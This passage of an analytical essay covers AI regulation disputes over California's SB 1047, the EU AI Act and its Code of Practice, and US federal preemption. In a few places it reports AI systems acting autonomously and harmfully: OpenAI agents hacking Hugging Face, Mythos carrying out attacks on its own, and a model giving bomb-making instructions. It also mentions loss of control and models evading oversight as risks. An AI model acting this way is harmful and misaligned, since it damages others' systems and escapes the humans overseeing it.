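| *Open Letter*, September | Open models, start-ups, investment | None in the letter, a few in signatories' messages |

The doubts were central only in short remarks by individuals. The formal letters either left them out or would have made much the same case without them. The doubts could still matter, since a busy legislator may remember "no existential threat" better than an argument about cloud prices. But an opponent who came to believe that language models could reason would have had little cause to change sides, because nearly all of the listed objections would still apply.

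### How supporters answered

Supporters mostly answered the charge that the dangers were imaginary, and did not try to prove that language models reason. On August 7, Bengio and Hinton wrote to California's leaders with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). The four were replying to investors who had dismissed the bill as a response to "science fiction scenarios". They admitted that the risks were uncertain in nature and timing, but judged them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, and thought some could emerge within years.

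They also argued, to people who disagreed with that judgment, that if the dangers were imaginary, companies should not mind "being held accountable" for reducing them. This works for part of the bill, since a developer whose model cannot cause a catastrophe will never have to pay damages for one. But the developer would still have to pay for tests, audits and security, and a lawsuit can be expensive even when it fails. The argument therefore answers complaints about liability better than complaints about compliance costs. On costs, Bengio and colleagues replied that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, that it required no license and that large developers had already promised to do much of what it demanded.

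In his own reply to Li, *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) cited a harm that had already happened. People were using an open image model on a huge scale to make child sexual abuse material, in breach of its terms of use, and the developer could no longer withdraw the model. This example does not depend on a theory of machine intelligence, since an image generator can do damage without reasoning. It shows that releasing a model can be irreversible, but not that language models could help someone cause mass casualties.

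Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, answered the members of Congress more directly in *Setting the Record Straight*. He wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". He cited reports that AI systems had given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and a study in which researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with "rudimentary" hacking abilities. These were early signs of danger, well short of a critical harm. His stronger argument was that society does not usually wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it, and that the bill required only reasonable care.

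Gandhi also corrected Lofgren's claim that the bill required companies to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist yet. He replied that the bill contained no such requirement, and that the federal standards agency had published detailed guidance in July. He largely agreed with the members about present harms. He said that SB 1047 did not deal with deepfakes or misinformation, and that his group was working on separate laws against some of these harms.

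The sponsors also rejected the word "existential", and Wiener and two of the bill's co-sponsors told Lovely that they were much more concerned about catastrophes far short of human extinction. This answers the quotation in the August 27 letter, because a system can help kill thousands of people without threatening the species. Lovely also thought the technology industry's case was inconsistent, because it is hard to argue both that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution and that it could not possibly enable a catastrophe. This criticism applies to investors who promise vast benefits, but not to someone like Lemley, who made no such promises. Gary Marcus supported the bill even though he is one of the best-known critics of language models.

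### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected to the bill's use of size because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. He warned that a law for the largest models could therefore give the public a false sense of security. His objection assumes that models below the threshold might cause severe harm, so it is close to the opposite of a doubt about large language models, though it could easily be mistaken for one. Taken by itself, the objection supports a broader law.

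Newsom does call AI "a technology still in its infancy" in the message, but he does so to argue for adaptable rules. He wrote that AI's capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace", that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted". His demand for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems is the closest he came to Lofgren's request. He wanted better evidence of where the technology was going, but did not suggest that it had reached its limits.

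His other complaint was that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of where people used it. This is a version of Ng's argument for regulating uses. On his blog, thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill addressed whether a model was safe to release and did not restrict its functions. Once a general model is released, people can use it for almost any purpose. The reply is strongest for open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still watch for misuse and block it.

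Many of the bill's supporters doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons for the veto. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that, according to the veto message, the bill both "doesn’t go far enough" and "goes too far". Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect" on the industry only weeks earlier, and thought Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that covered smaller models. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reasons were worry about innovation, industry pressure or Newsom's presidential ambitions.

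That suspicion is plausible, because a governor who wanted smaller models covered could have asked for an amendment. But it is not evidence that doubts about language models played a larger role, since none of the motives Mowshowitz listed depends on them. Lobbyists may have raised such doubts with Newsom in private, but he publicly rejected them in the passage where he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

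Lofgren praised the veto for reasons closer to those in Newsom's veto message. House Science Committee Democrats quoted her as saying that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and that the federal government should handle them. Newsom agreed with her about the need for evidence, but wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act.

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom would also work with Li and other experts on a scientific analysis of frontier models. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the resulting working group had to study the models' capabilities and "attendant risks". Wiener then wrote SB 53, which turned some of the companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties.

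## The EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose models

The European Union had a similar dispute in November 2023, ten months before Newsom's veto. With the AI Act nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI models. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued that nothing these models did required new law. Two years later, scientists who doubted that AI was close to human reasoning reached a very different conclusion about policy.

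### The deadlock of November 2023

By late October 2023, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, seemed close to a deal. Parliament had dropped its plan to put the same duties on every foundation model, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a tiered draft on November 5. It would have required every provider to document its model's performance and limits, and providers of the most powerful models to also assess systemic risks and accept audits. At a technical meeting on November 9, some member states objected to any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

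France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Under its limited mandatory rules, each developer would have to publish a model card, a document that describes a model's capabilities, intended uses and limits, along with results of tests for bias and security. Companies could report breaches of a developer's code of conduct to a governance body, which would make suspected violations public. There would be no penalties at first, and the EU could add them later only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches and a further study supported sanctions.

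The three governments wanted room for European companies to grow, and they argued that the risks lie in applications of AI and not in the technology itself. They did not say that language models were weak or unable to reason. They wanted the codes of conduct to protect the models against abuse, which would be pointless if nobody could do much harm with them. Their objection to "untested norms" was about the rules.

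Kohn and van Neerven attributed the change of position to pressure from national AI companies. Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha feared that regulation would leave them further behind their American and Chinese competitors. Business leaders had attacked an earlier draft on similar grounds in *Open Letter EU AI Act*. They wrote that Europe's future depended on joining the "technological avant-garde" in fields such as generative AI, which suggests they did not consider the technology a fad.

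### Mensch's comparison with a programming language

Mensch went further than the governments. In a statement that Willison (2023) reposted on November 16, he pointed out that nobody regulates the programming language C even though people can write malware in it, and that governments instead ban the malware and strengthen networks. He said language models offer "a higher level of abstraction than the C language" and concluded that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

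Abstraction here means how much detail a programmer can leave out. Machine code specifies every elementary step for the processor. One line of C can stand for several of those steps, and a program called a compiler fills them in. A person can describe a program in English and leave nearly all the detail to a language model. On this view, language models continue a long trend in programming tools, and the earlier tools needed no special law.

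This comparison has some merit. Both C and a language model have many harmless uses that their makers cannot foresee, and in both cases the person who spreads the malware commits the crime.

But a compiler only translates a program that someone has already worked out. It cannot help someone who does not know how to break into a network, whereas a language model may be able to supply the missing knowledge. Six weeks before Mensch's statement, for example, Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that Mistral's own first model would give detailed bomb-making instructions, which models from Meta, OpenAI and Google refused to provide. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said. He wanted a model that could answer anything, and thought application makers should then add limits, using tools from companies like his.

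Those refusals also show that model developers have a kind of control that programming language designers lack. A C compiler has no practical way to distinguish an attacker's program from a security tester's. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, though imperfectly, and a law can require them to try.

The analogy also leaves out how developers learn what a model can do. A written standard defines what a C program means, but a model's abilities emerge from training, and its developer often discovers them only through tests. A duty to test can therefore produce information that nobody had before. The comparison fits agents worst, because an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next one, while a C program follows rules that a programmer wrote.

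Mensch made Ng's argument for regulating uses and added a factual claim about how models behaved in late 2023. He did not say that they were unable to reason. By May 2026 he was describing their behavior quite differently, telling a French parliamentary inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. He added that Mistral's models and Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos.

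The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) quoted Mensch calling the discussion around Mythos "fear-mongering", but also saying "we must have control over this technology". His main concern was that if the French military let Mythos scan its source code, it might never be able to do without the American model. His position is compatible with regulating only how models are used. But models can orchestrate attacks, which programming languages cannot, so the claim that nothing in the models' behavior justifies new rules is much harder to defend now than it was in 2023. Mensch has also become less hostile to the Act. MLex's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* reported his view that it may have been premature and too focused on technology, but was not Europe's biggest problem.

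### The replies and the December compromise

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, challenged the comparison with ordinary tools in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). It pointed out that OpenAI and others sell access to their models as products, and argued that few other products can teach people to make malware or spread pathogens. It also doubted that self-regulation would work, since the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving a voluntary code on disinformation. Model cards had existed since 2019 and relied on developers' own assessments. The objections to voluntary codes would apply even to a much weaker technology, though the point about pathogens depends on what the models can do.

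Some critics of AI hype had argued for regulating these models without appealing to catastrophe. In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues warned lawmakers in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* against fitting the law too closely to the excitement over chatbots. They wanted rules to cover the development stage because some harms start there. Models had memorized and reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data, and had absorbed prejudices from it. A company that adapts such a model to screen job applicants usually cannot inspect that data, so it cannot fully fix these problems. The original developer can, and the researchers did not want it to escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer.

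None of this requires a model that can reason. If anything, a system that only recombines its training data seems more likely to leak a medical record or repeat a slur. LeCun used doubts about models' ability to reason to argue against regulating their development, but the same doubts can support regulating it when the harm comes from the training data.

More than 50 individuals and institutions signed the AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*. They included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, both well known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks. The signatories agreed that developers should have duties before a model reaches its users, a position that does not require agreement about AGI.

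Jascha Bareis's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), published during the deadlock, accused leading figures in the industry of using the hype around ChatGPT to pressure regulators. Bareis thought that none of the big technology companies' inventions deserved to be called a social revolution, yet he considered foundation models high-risk and wanted them regulated before release. He argued that because a few companies own the computers and data needed to build these models, a security gap or bias in one model can spread to hospitals, schools and credit checks.

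The legal scholar Philipp Hacker made the economic version of this point. Suppose a flaw costs C to fix in the model itself, or c to fix in each of n applications built on it. Fixing the model is cheaper whenever

C < n × c,

and for a widely used model n may run into the thousands. Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, concluded that self-regulation was inefficient as well as dangerous. The reasoning covers only flaws that a developer can fix in advance. Whether a bank treats an applicant fairly also depends on what the bank does with the model's output.

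Hacker also cited an estimate that compliance would account for about 1 percent of total development costs, even for models somewhat less advanced than GPT-4. If that is right, the rules could hardly have crippled Mistral. But the estimate came from The Future Society, several of whose staff had signed the April statement in favor of regulation.

On November 19 the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and negotiators reached a deal on December 8. The deal set up a two-tier system with binding duties, although France, Germany and Italy had opposed having two tiers. It kept part of their idea in the codes of practice, which the Commission can approve and companies can use to show that they comply. As Hacker read the rules, open-source models were also exempt from the minimum standards unless they posed systemic risk. He called those standards "extremely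 toothless" and wanted safety testing for every foundation model.

Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many tests. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) used the model to illustrate what the negotiators had left out, including basic safety standards and a way to deal with the problem of open models.

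### The letter to von der Leyen

The doubts returned in 2025 over a remark in a speech on the EU budget. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained that 90 percent of the budget is allocated from the start and argued for more flexibility. As an example of how quickly circumstances change, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected it "already next year", meaning 2026. She did not mention AI rules.

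In an open letter published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), 73 scientists asked Ursula von der Leyen on November 10 to withdraw her statement about superintelligence (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The ICCL had already used a freedom of information request to find the source of her forecast. Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025) reported that the Commission had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories dismissed these as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025).

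According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission replied that it was saying only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. This is much weaker than von der Leyen's statement.

The complaint about sources is strong. All three executives run companies that gain when people expect rapid progress, so a public body should have checked their forecasts with someone else, even if the forecasts proved correct. The signatories also called the statement inaccurate, and the models of 2026 have made that judgment much harder to defend.

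Two of them described the consequences for policy a week later, when the letter had more than 200 signatures. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argued that hype leads governments to buy too much AI and build too many data centers. They objected to the Commission's "AI first" policy, which encourages organizations to consider AI as a possible solution in all strategic decisions. They also pointed to the cost of the Commission's own generative AI project, an estimated 7 million euros over three years, and to the EU's plan to triple data center capacity within five to seven years. Data centers already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

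The signatories also worried about regulation, because they believed a Commission that takes its forecasts from technology executives would be worse at regulating their companies. The press statement, reposted as *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, said that Europeans already faced discrimination, privacy violations and other harms from AI, and accused von der Leyen of promoting hype instead of dealing with them.

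The scientists asked von der Leyen to retract her statement, assess marketing claims carefully and seek impartial evidence. They did not ask her to repeal, weaken or strengthen the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Some of the people behind the letter supported regulation. Abeba Birhane, who wrote the article with Kris Shrishak, had also signed the April 2023 statement that called for duties on model developers. The ICCL had welcomed the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. A month before the letter, RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government* reported that the ICCL wanted Ireland to enforce the Act through an independent office with its own budget and technical experts. The more than 200 people behind the letter may well have disagreed about details, but the letter does not support the view that weak models need no rules.

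### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers only in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to November 14, 2024. For models with systemic risk, the drafters had to decide which dangers every provider must assess, and doubts about speculative risk influenced that decision.

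The first draft's list included offensive cyber capabilities, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control over powerful autonomous models, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code*. Hugging Face, which took part in the drafting, complained in its *EU AI Act* of an "over-representation of remote and speculative risks". The company traced this to definitions from some large developers. It thought the emphasis would shut out smaller organizations and was unlikely to prevent harm effectively. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it had an interest in rules that small developers could follow, but it was asking to change the Code's priorities rather than drop it.

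The drafters went in the opposite direction, and their third draft, of March 2025, required providers to assess only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* noted that the drafters had moved discrimination to an optional list.

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital rights group CDT blamed a narrow reading of the Act. The Act links systemic risk to capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models, and the drafters seemed to count a risk only if those capabilities caused it. That reading excludes discrimination, because an old, cheap model can discriminate too, but includes help with a biological weapon, which might take the best model available. CDT replied that the Act's own examples of systemic risk include harmful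 bias and discrimination.

According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters also argued that a developer cannot know all the later uses of a general model, so the companies that build on it should take responsibility for fundamental rights. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument in 2023 to oppose any binding rules for foundation models. The drafters used it to remove discrimination from the Code's compulsory list of risks, but they kept weapons on the list.

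Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they wrote that making the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups wrote that these risks arise in models as well as in applications. They argued that leaving these risks out while keeping loss of control could mislead developers about the dangers of their own models.

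The final Code kept the four named risks. Providers must also consider a wider range of possible harms, including those to public health and fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, joined other AI experts in an open letter urging von der Leyen to resist last-minute attacks on the Code. In this dispute, people who thought catastrophic risks received too much attention mostly wanted developers to assess more kinds of harm.

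### The Digital Omnibus

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act that year, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties apply to uses such as screening job applicants and judging whether people can repay loans. The duties for general-purpose models already applied, so the delay affected rules on uses, the kind of rules that critics of model regulation tend to prefer.

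Doubts about language models seem to have played little part in the public argument. Civil-society groups opposed the changes on procedural and human rights grounds in *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter to lawmakers. In The54's letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), 59 European scientists, entrepreneurs and business leaders called the first Omnibus "a welcome start". They wanted simpler rules because they believed AI was the defining technological change of the era and Europe was falling behind. Neither letter shows what persuaded individual legislators, some of whom may have privately thought AI overhyped.

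In September 2026 von der Leyen set out a vision of Europe shaping the AI race. Skeptical members of the European Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This objection concerns the EU's power over foreign companies and applies however capable their models are.

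## Federal preemption of state AI laws in the United States

The American dispute over preemption has mostly been about which level of government should regulate AI. Doubts about how far language models would advance entered the debate in August 2025, after the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. That November, a leaked draft of an executive order dismissed the danger of catastrophe as speculative, but President Trump signed a version without that passage.

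### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for a decade. Duffy reported in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* that it covered existing and proposed laws, including those against sexually explicit and political deepfakes. The Senate Commerce Committee released its own version on June 5, 2025, and tied it to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

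Microsoft, Meta and other major technology companies made the proposed moratorium on state AI laws their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios also backed it, as did David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. Some technology leaders wanted a single federal law instead of a patchwork of state ones, but the moratorium contained no federal rules to replace the laws it would have suspended.

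Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reported that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that the Senate text would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. She and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws. The deal then collapsed, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing the amendment that removed the moratorium. The Markup reported that other Republican dissenters warned about deepfakes, lost jobs and the rights of state governments.

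Their objections had little to do with catastrophic risk. No state had yet enacted a frontier AI law. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act only that June, and Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September. Doubts about language models would not have helped the moratorium's supporters much, since deepfake laws address something that cheap software can already do.

### GPT-5 and the "doomer narratives"

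OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people who had expected a dramatic leap. Soon afterwards Sacks posted on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduced the whole post and endorsed it.

Sacks said that the people he called doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He argued that this prediction did not match what had happened. The leading models had similar scores on standard tests, and companies kept overtaking one another with each release, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had taken off. Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, and none was becoming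 all-knowing.

He praised "strong improvement" in the quality and price of language models, and welcomed the competition between five American companies because it helped the United States in its race with China. His doubts were about autonomy and AGI. He wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own goals, and that people had to prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process. He considered predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself".

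The weakness in this reasoning is timing. People who fear a takeoff expect it to start once AI can do most of the work of improving AI. Until then they expect ordinary competition, just as Sacks does. Let T be the claim that a takeoff will happen within a few years, and E the observation that the leading models were close together in August 2025. By Bayes' rule,

P(T | E) / P(not T | E) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | not T)]

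Suppose the observation had a 90 percent chance of occurring if no takeoff is coming and an 80 percent chance if one is coming a few years later. Someone who had put the probability of a takeoff at 50 percent should then lower it to about 47 percent. The observation is strong evidence only against the expectation that a takeoff would be visible by mid-2025. Sacks partly allowed for this when he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

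Sacks's other conclusion, that several strong competitors would produce a balance of power, addresses the fear of one machine or company ruling everyone, but it is less reassuring about misuse. If one model can help attackers break into a power grid, five similar competing models give them more places to look for help. Sacks also expected open models to offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, and a developer cannot recall an open model. His remark about heavy prompting also soon became outdated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without a person directing each step, although people had set their original task.

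Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made a stronger claim. He wrote on X that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". He did not define "imminent" or "AGI" in the post, but promised to write about it separately.

### Marcus and Mowshowitz

Gary Marcus, who had supported SB 1047, challenged the scaling hypothesis in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (Marcus, 2025), published in the *New York Times* on September 3. The hypothesis is that training on more data with more hardware will eventually produce AGI, by which Marcus meant AI as smart and flexible as any human expert. He wrote that xAI's Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, that Meta's much larger Llama 4 had mostly disappointed, and that GPT-5 still made things up and failed some simple questions.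 He concluded that scaling had "lost steam" and that the chances of AGI by 2027 seemed "remote".

Like LeCun, Marcus thought language models lack a proper world model, which he believed caused many of these errors. He pointed out that language models made illegal chess moves no matter how many games they had trained on. His remedies included building in basic concepts such as time, space and causality, and combining neural networks with older AI methods based on logic.

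His policy position was the opposite of the White House's. He complained that the government had let AI companies "lead a charmed life with almost zero regulation", and he wanted laws against harms including deepfakes, misinformation and cybercrime. He and Krishnan largely agreed about the near future of AGI, so that forecast cannot explain their disagreement about regulation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended SB 1047, replied to both men that GPT-5 was on trend. He conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch and that the model was only a modest step beyond its immediate predecessors, but he thought the fair comparison was with GPT-4, over which it was a very large improvement. OpenAI had released only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had absorbed much of the gain in small steps. He also disputed that GPT-5 was evidence against scaling,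 because OpenAI had designed it to run cheaply and had not made it much larger. A different OpenAI system had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of doing so by 2025.

Mowshowitz mainly objected to the policy conclusion drawn from the forecast. He thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant the next six months or perhaps a year, but he objected to treating "not this year" as though it meant "not for decades". He noted that Marcus himself, when pressed on X, thought AGI could plausibly take 8 to 15 years. Even the long end of that range would put AGI at about 2040.

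A small probability also adds up. Suppose the chance of AGI over the next 16 months is only 2 percent and stays at that rate. Five years contain 3.75 such periods, so the chance of AGI within five years is

1 − 0.98^3.75 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percent, and more if the rate rises as the technology improves. That figure does not tell a legislature which law to pass. It does show that a person can dismiss AGI in the next year or so and still have reason to prepare for it.

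### From the August post to the December order

Sacks's post did not mention state laws or preemption, and he had backed the moratorium before GPT-5 came out. The disappointment over GPT-5 therefore cannot explain why the administration first wanted preemption, though it may have given officials another reason to try again.

Republicans in Congress tried again in November, seeking to attach preemption to the annual defense bill over objections from Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida, while the White House prepared an executive order. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* published a draft dated November 19, which *Rumored Trump EO* also reproduced. The draft described California's SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose significant catastrophic risk. It also attributed such laws to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based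 regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture here means shaping rules to burden smaller or open-model competitors.

In the order's known history, these two phrases come closest to the August argument. Both treat warnings of catastrophe as unfounded, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Nguyen's *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* portrayed the draft as Sacks's attempt to become the gatekeeper of American AI policy. The text partly supports this. It would have given him a consulting role in the task force that would sue states, the Commerce Department's review of their laws and a possible federal disclosure standard. He would also have helped write the administration's proposal to Congress.

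But the draft contains no reference to GPT-5, AGI or the limits of language models. Calling a claim "speculative" is a criticism of its evidence, and someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful can still make it. The draft even describes the present as the earliest days of a "technological revolution". One of its main legal arguments, that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, also has a different origin. *Transformer* traced it to an idea that Andreessen Horowitz had published in September, and the firm had argued much the same against SB 1047 a year earlier.

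The White House seemed to shelve the draft, and Congress again failed to pass a moratorium. On December 8, Trump and Sacks announced that an order was coming after all. Trump warned that AI would be "destroyed in its infancy" if every state made its own rules. Sacks predicted "50 different AI models for 50 different states" and a regulatory morass "worse than Europe" that would let China "race ahead", according to Webull.

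The order Trump signed on December 11 omitted the earlier version's criticism of California and accusation of fear-based regulatory capture. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) compared the two versions and found that the final one named only Colorado, whose law against algorithmic discrimination applied to uses of AI such as hiring. In the Federal Register text, Trump complained of 50 different regulatory regimes, laws that put "ideological bias" into models, and states that regulate beyond their borders. Above all, he wanted the United States to win a race with its adversaries. The order does not argue that catastrophic risk is imaginary.

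Nobody has explained the deletions publicly. DLA Piper noted that, on the same day, Hochul sent the RAISE Act back to New York's legislature with changes that would make it almost identical to California's SB 53. The firm suggested that politicians might be settling on what kind of state law was acceptable. But SB 53 might still have been at risk, because it is largely a disclosure law and the order told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

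The speeches at the signing were consistent with the final text. Cruz said that if China won the race, its values of surveillance and centralized control would shape all of AI, and Sacks promised to "push back" on "the most onerous examples of state regulations" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Trump wanted companies to have "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, 2025), which suggests he thought there was something to approve.

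Sacks connects the August post to the December order because he wrote the post and had a formal role under the order. The draft also shares a theme with the post. But the public record does not show that anyone at the White House used GPT-5's shortcomings as a reason for the order.

### Preemption with frontier rules attached

At Davos in January 2026, Sacks again appealed to competition with China. "If we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states," he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race." *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reported that Sacks also called American gloom about AI a "self-inflicted injury". Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI did more good than harm, compared with only 39 percent in the United States.

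The number of state laws was hypothetical and rather inflated. *Reason* had counted nearly 100 laws in force the previous summer and nearly 1,000 proposals, many of which would presumably never pass. Few of them concerned frontier models.

The administration had some success against Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency had no power to override state AI laws.

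In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that combined three years of preemption with federal duties for frontier developers. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they judged whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have had to address the risk of a model evading human oversight while in use inside the company. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

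A document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and said state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft also covered less dramatic state rules, such as a California requirement to publish summaries of training data.

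The 2025 draft order had criticized California's law on the grounds that catastrophic risk was speculative, whereas Trahan defended a bill that would displace the same law by saying that AI's threats to national security, safety and jobs were "here and growing by the day". Safety groups still opposed the preemption clause, so people who agreed that frontier AI was dangerous were now arguing about who should regulate it. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting the states a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it protected too little to justify overriding the states.

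### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Later in June the federal government went much further than a voluntary review by placing export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to disable both for all users. The government lifted the controls on Mythos and then on Fable about two weeks after imposing them, as Kahn recounted in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (2026).

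Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thought the United States was essentially running a licensing system for frontier models while officially denying it. Officials seemed to him to be making up the rules as they went. He described reports that the government was now working with leading developers on voluntary cybersecurity standards, so that a company that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release.

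Kahn explained that several public models could find many of the same software flaws as Mythos. Unlike them, Mythos could combine flaws into a working attack and carry it out without help. Critics have accused Anthropic of overselling the model, but the government treated it as a security problem. That response is hard to reconcile with a draft order from seven months earlier, which called catastrophic risk a purely speculative suspicion.

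The controls do not prove that officials had changed their minds about AI in general. Kahn suggested that Anthropic might have avoided the crisis with a different political strategy, so its poor relations with the White House may have mattered. The controls also had no direct connection to preemption. A White House can restrict one company's model on security grounds and still want to stop California from regulating it. The episode gives such a White House another argument for preemption, because states lack the intelligence agencies and the control over foreign trade that a national security problem may require. OpenAI made a similar case against SB 1047 in 2024.

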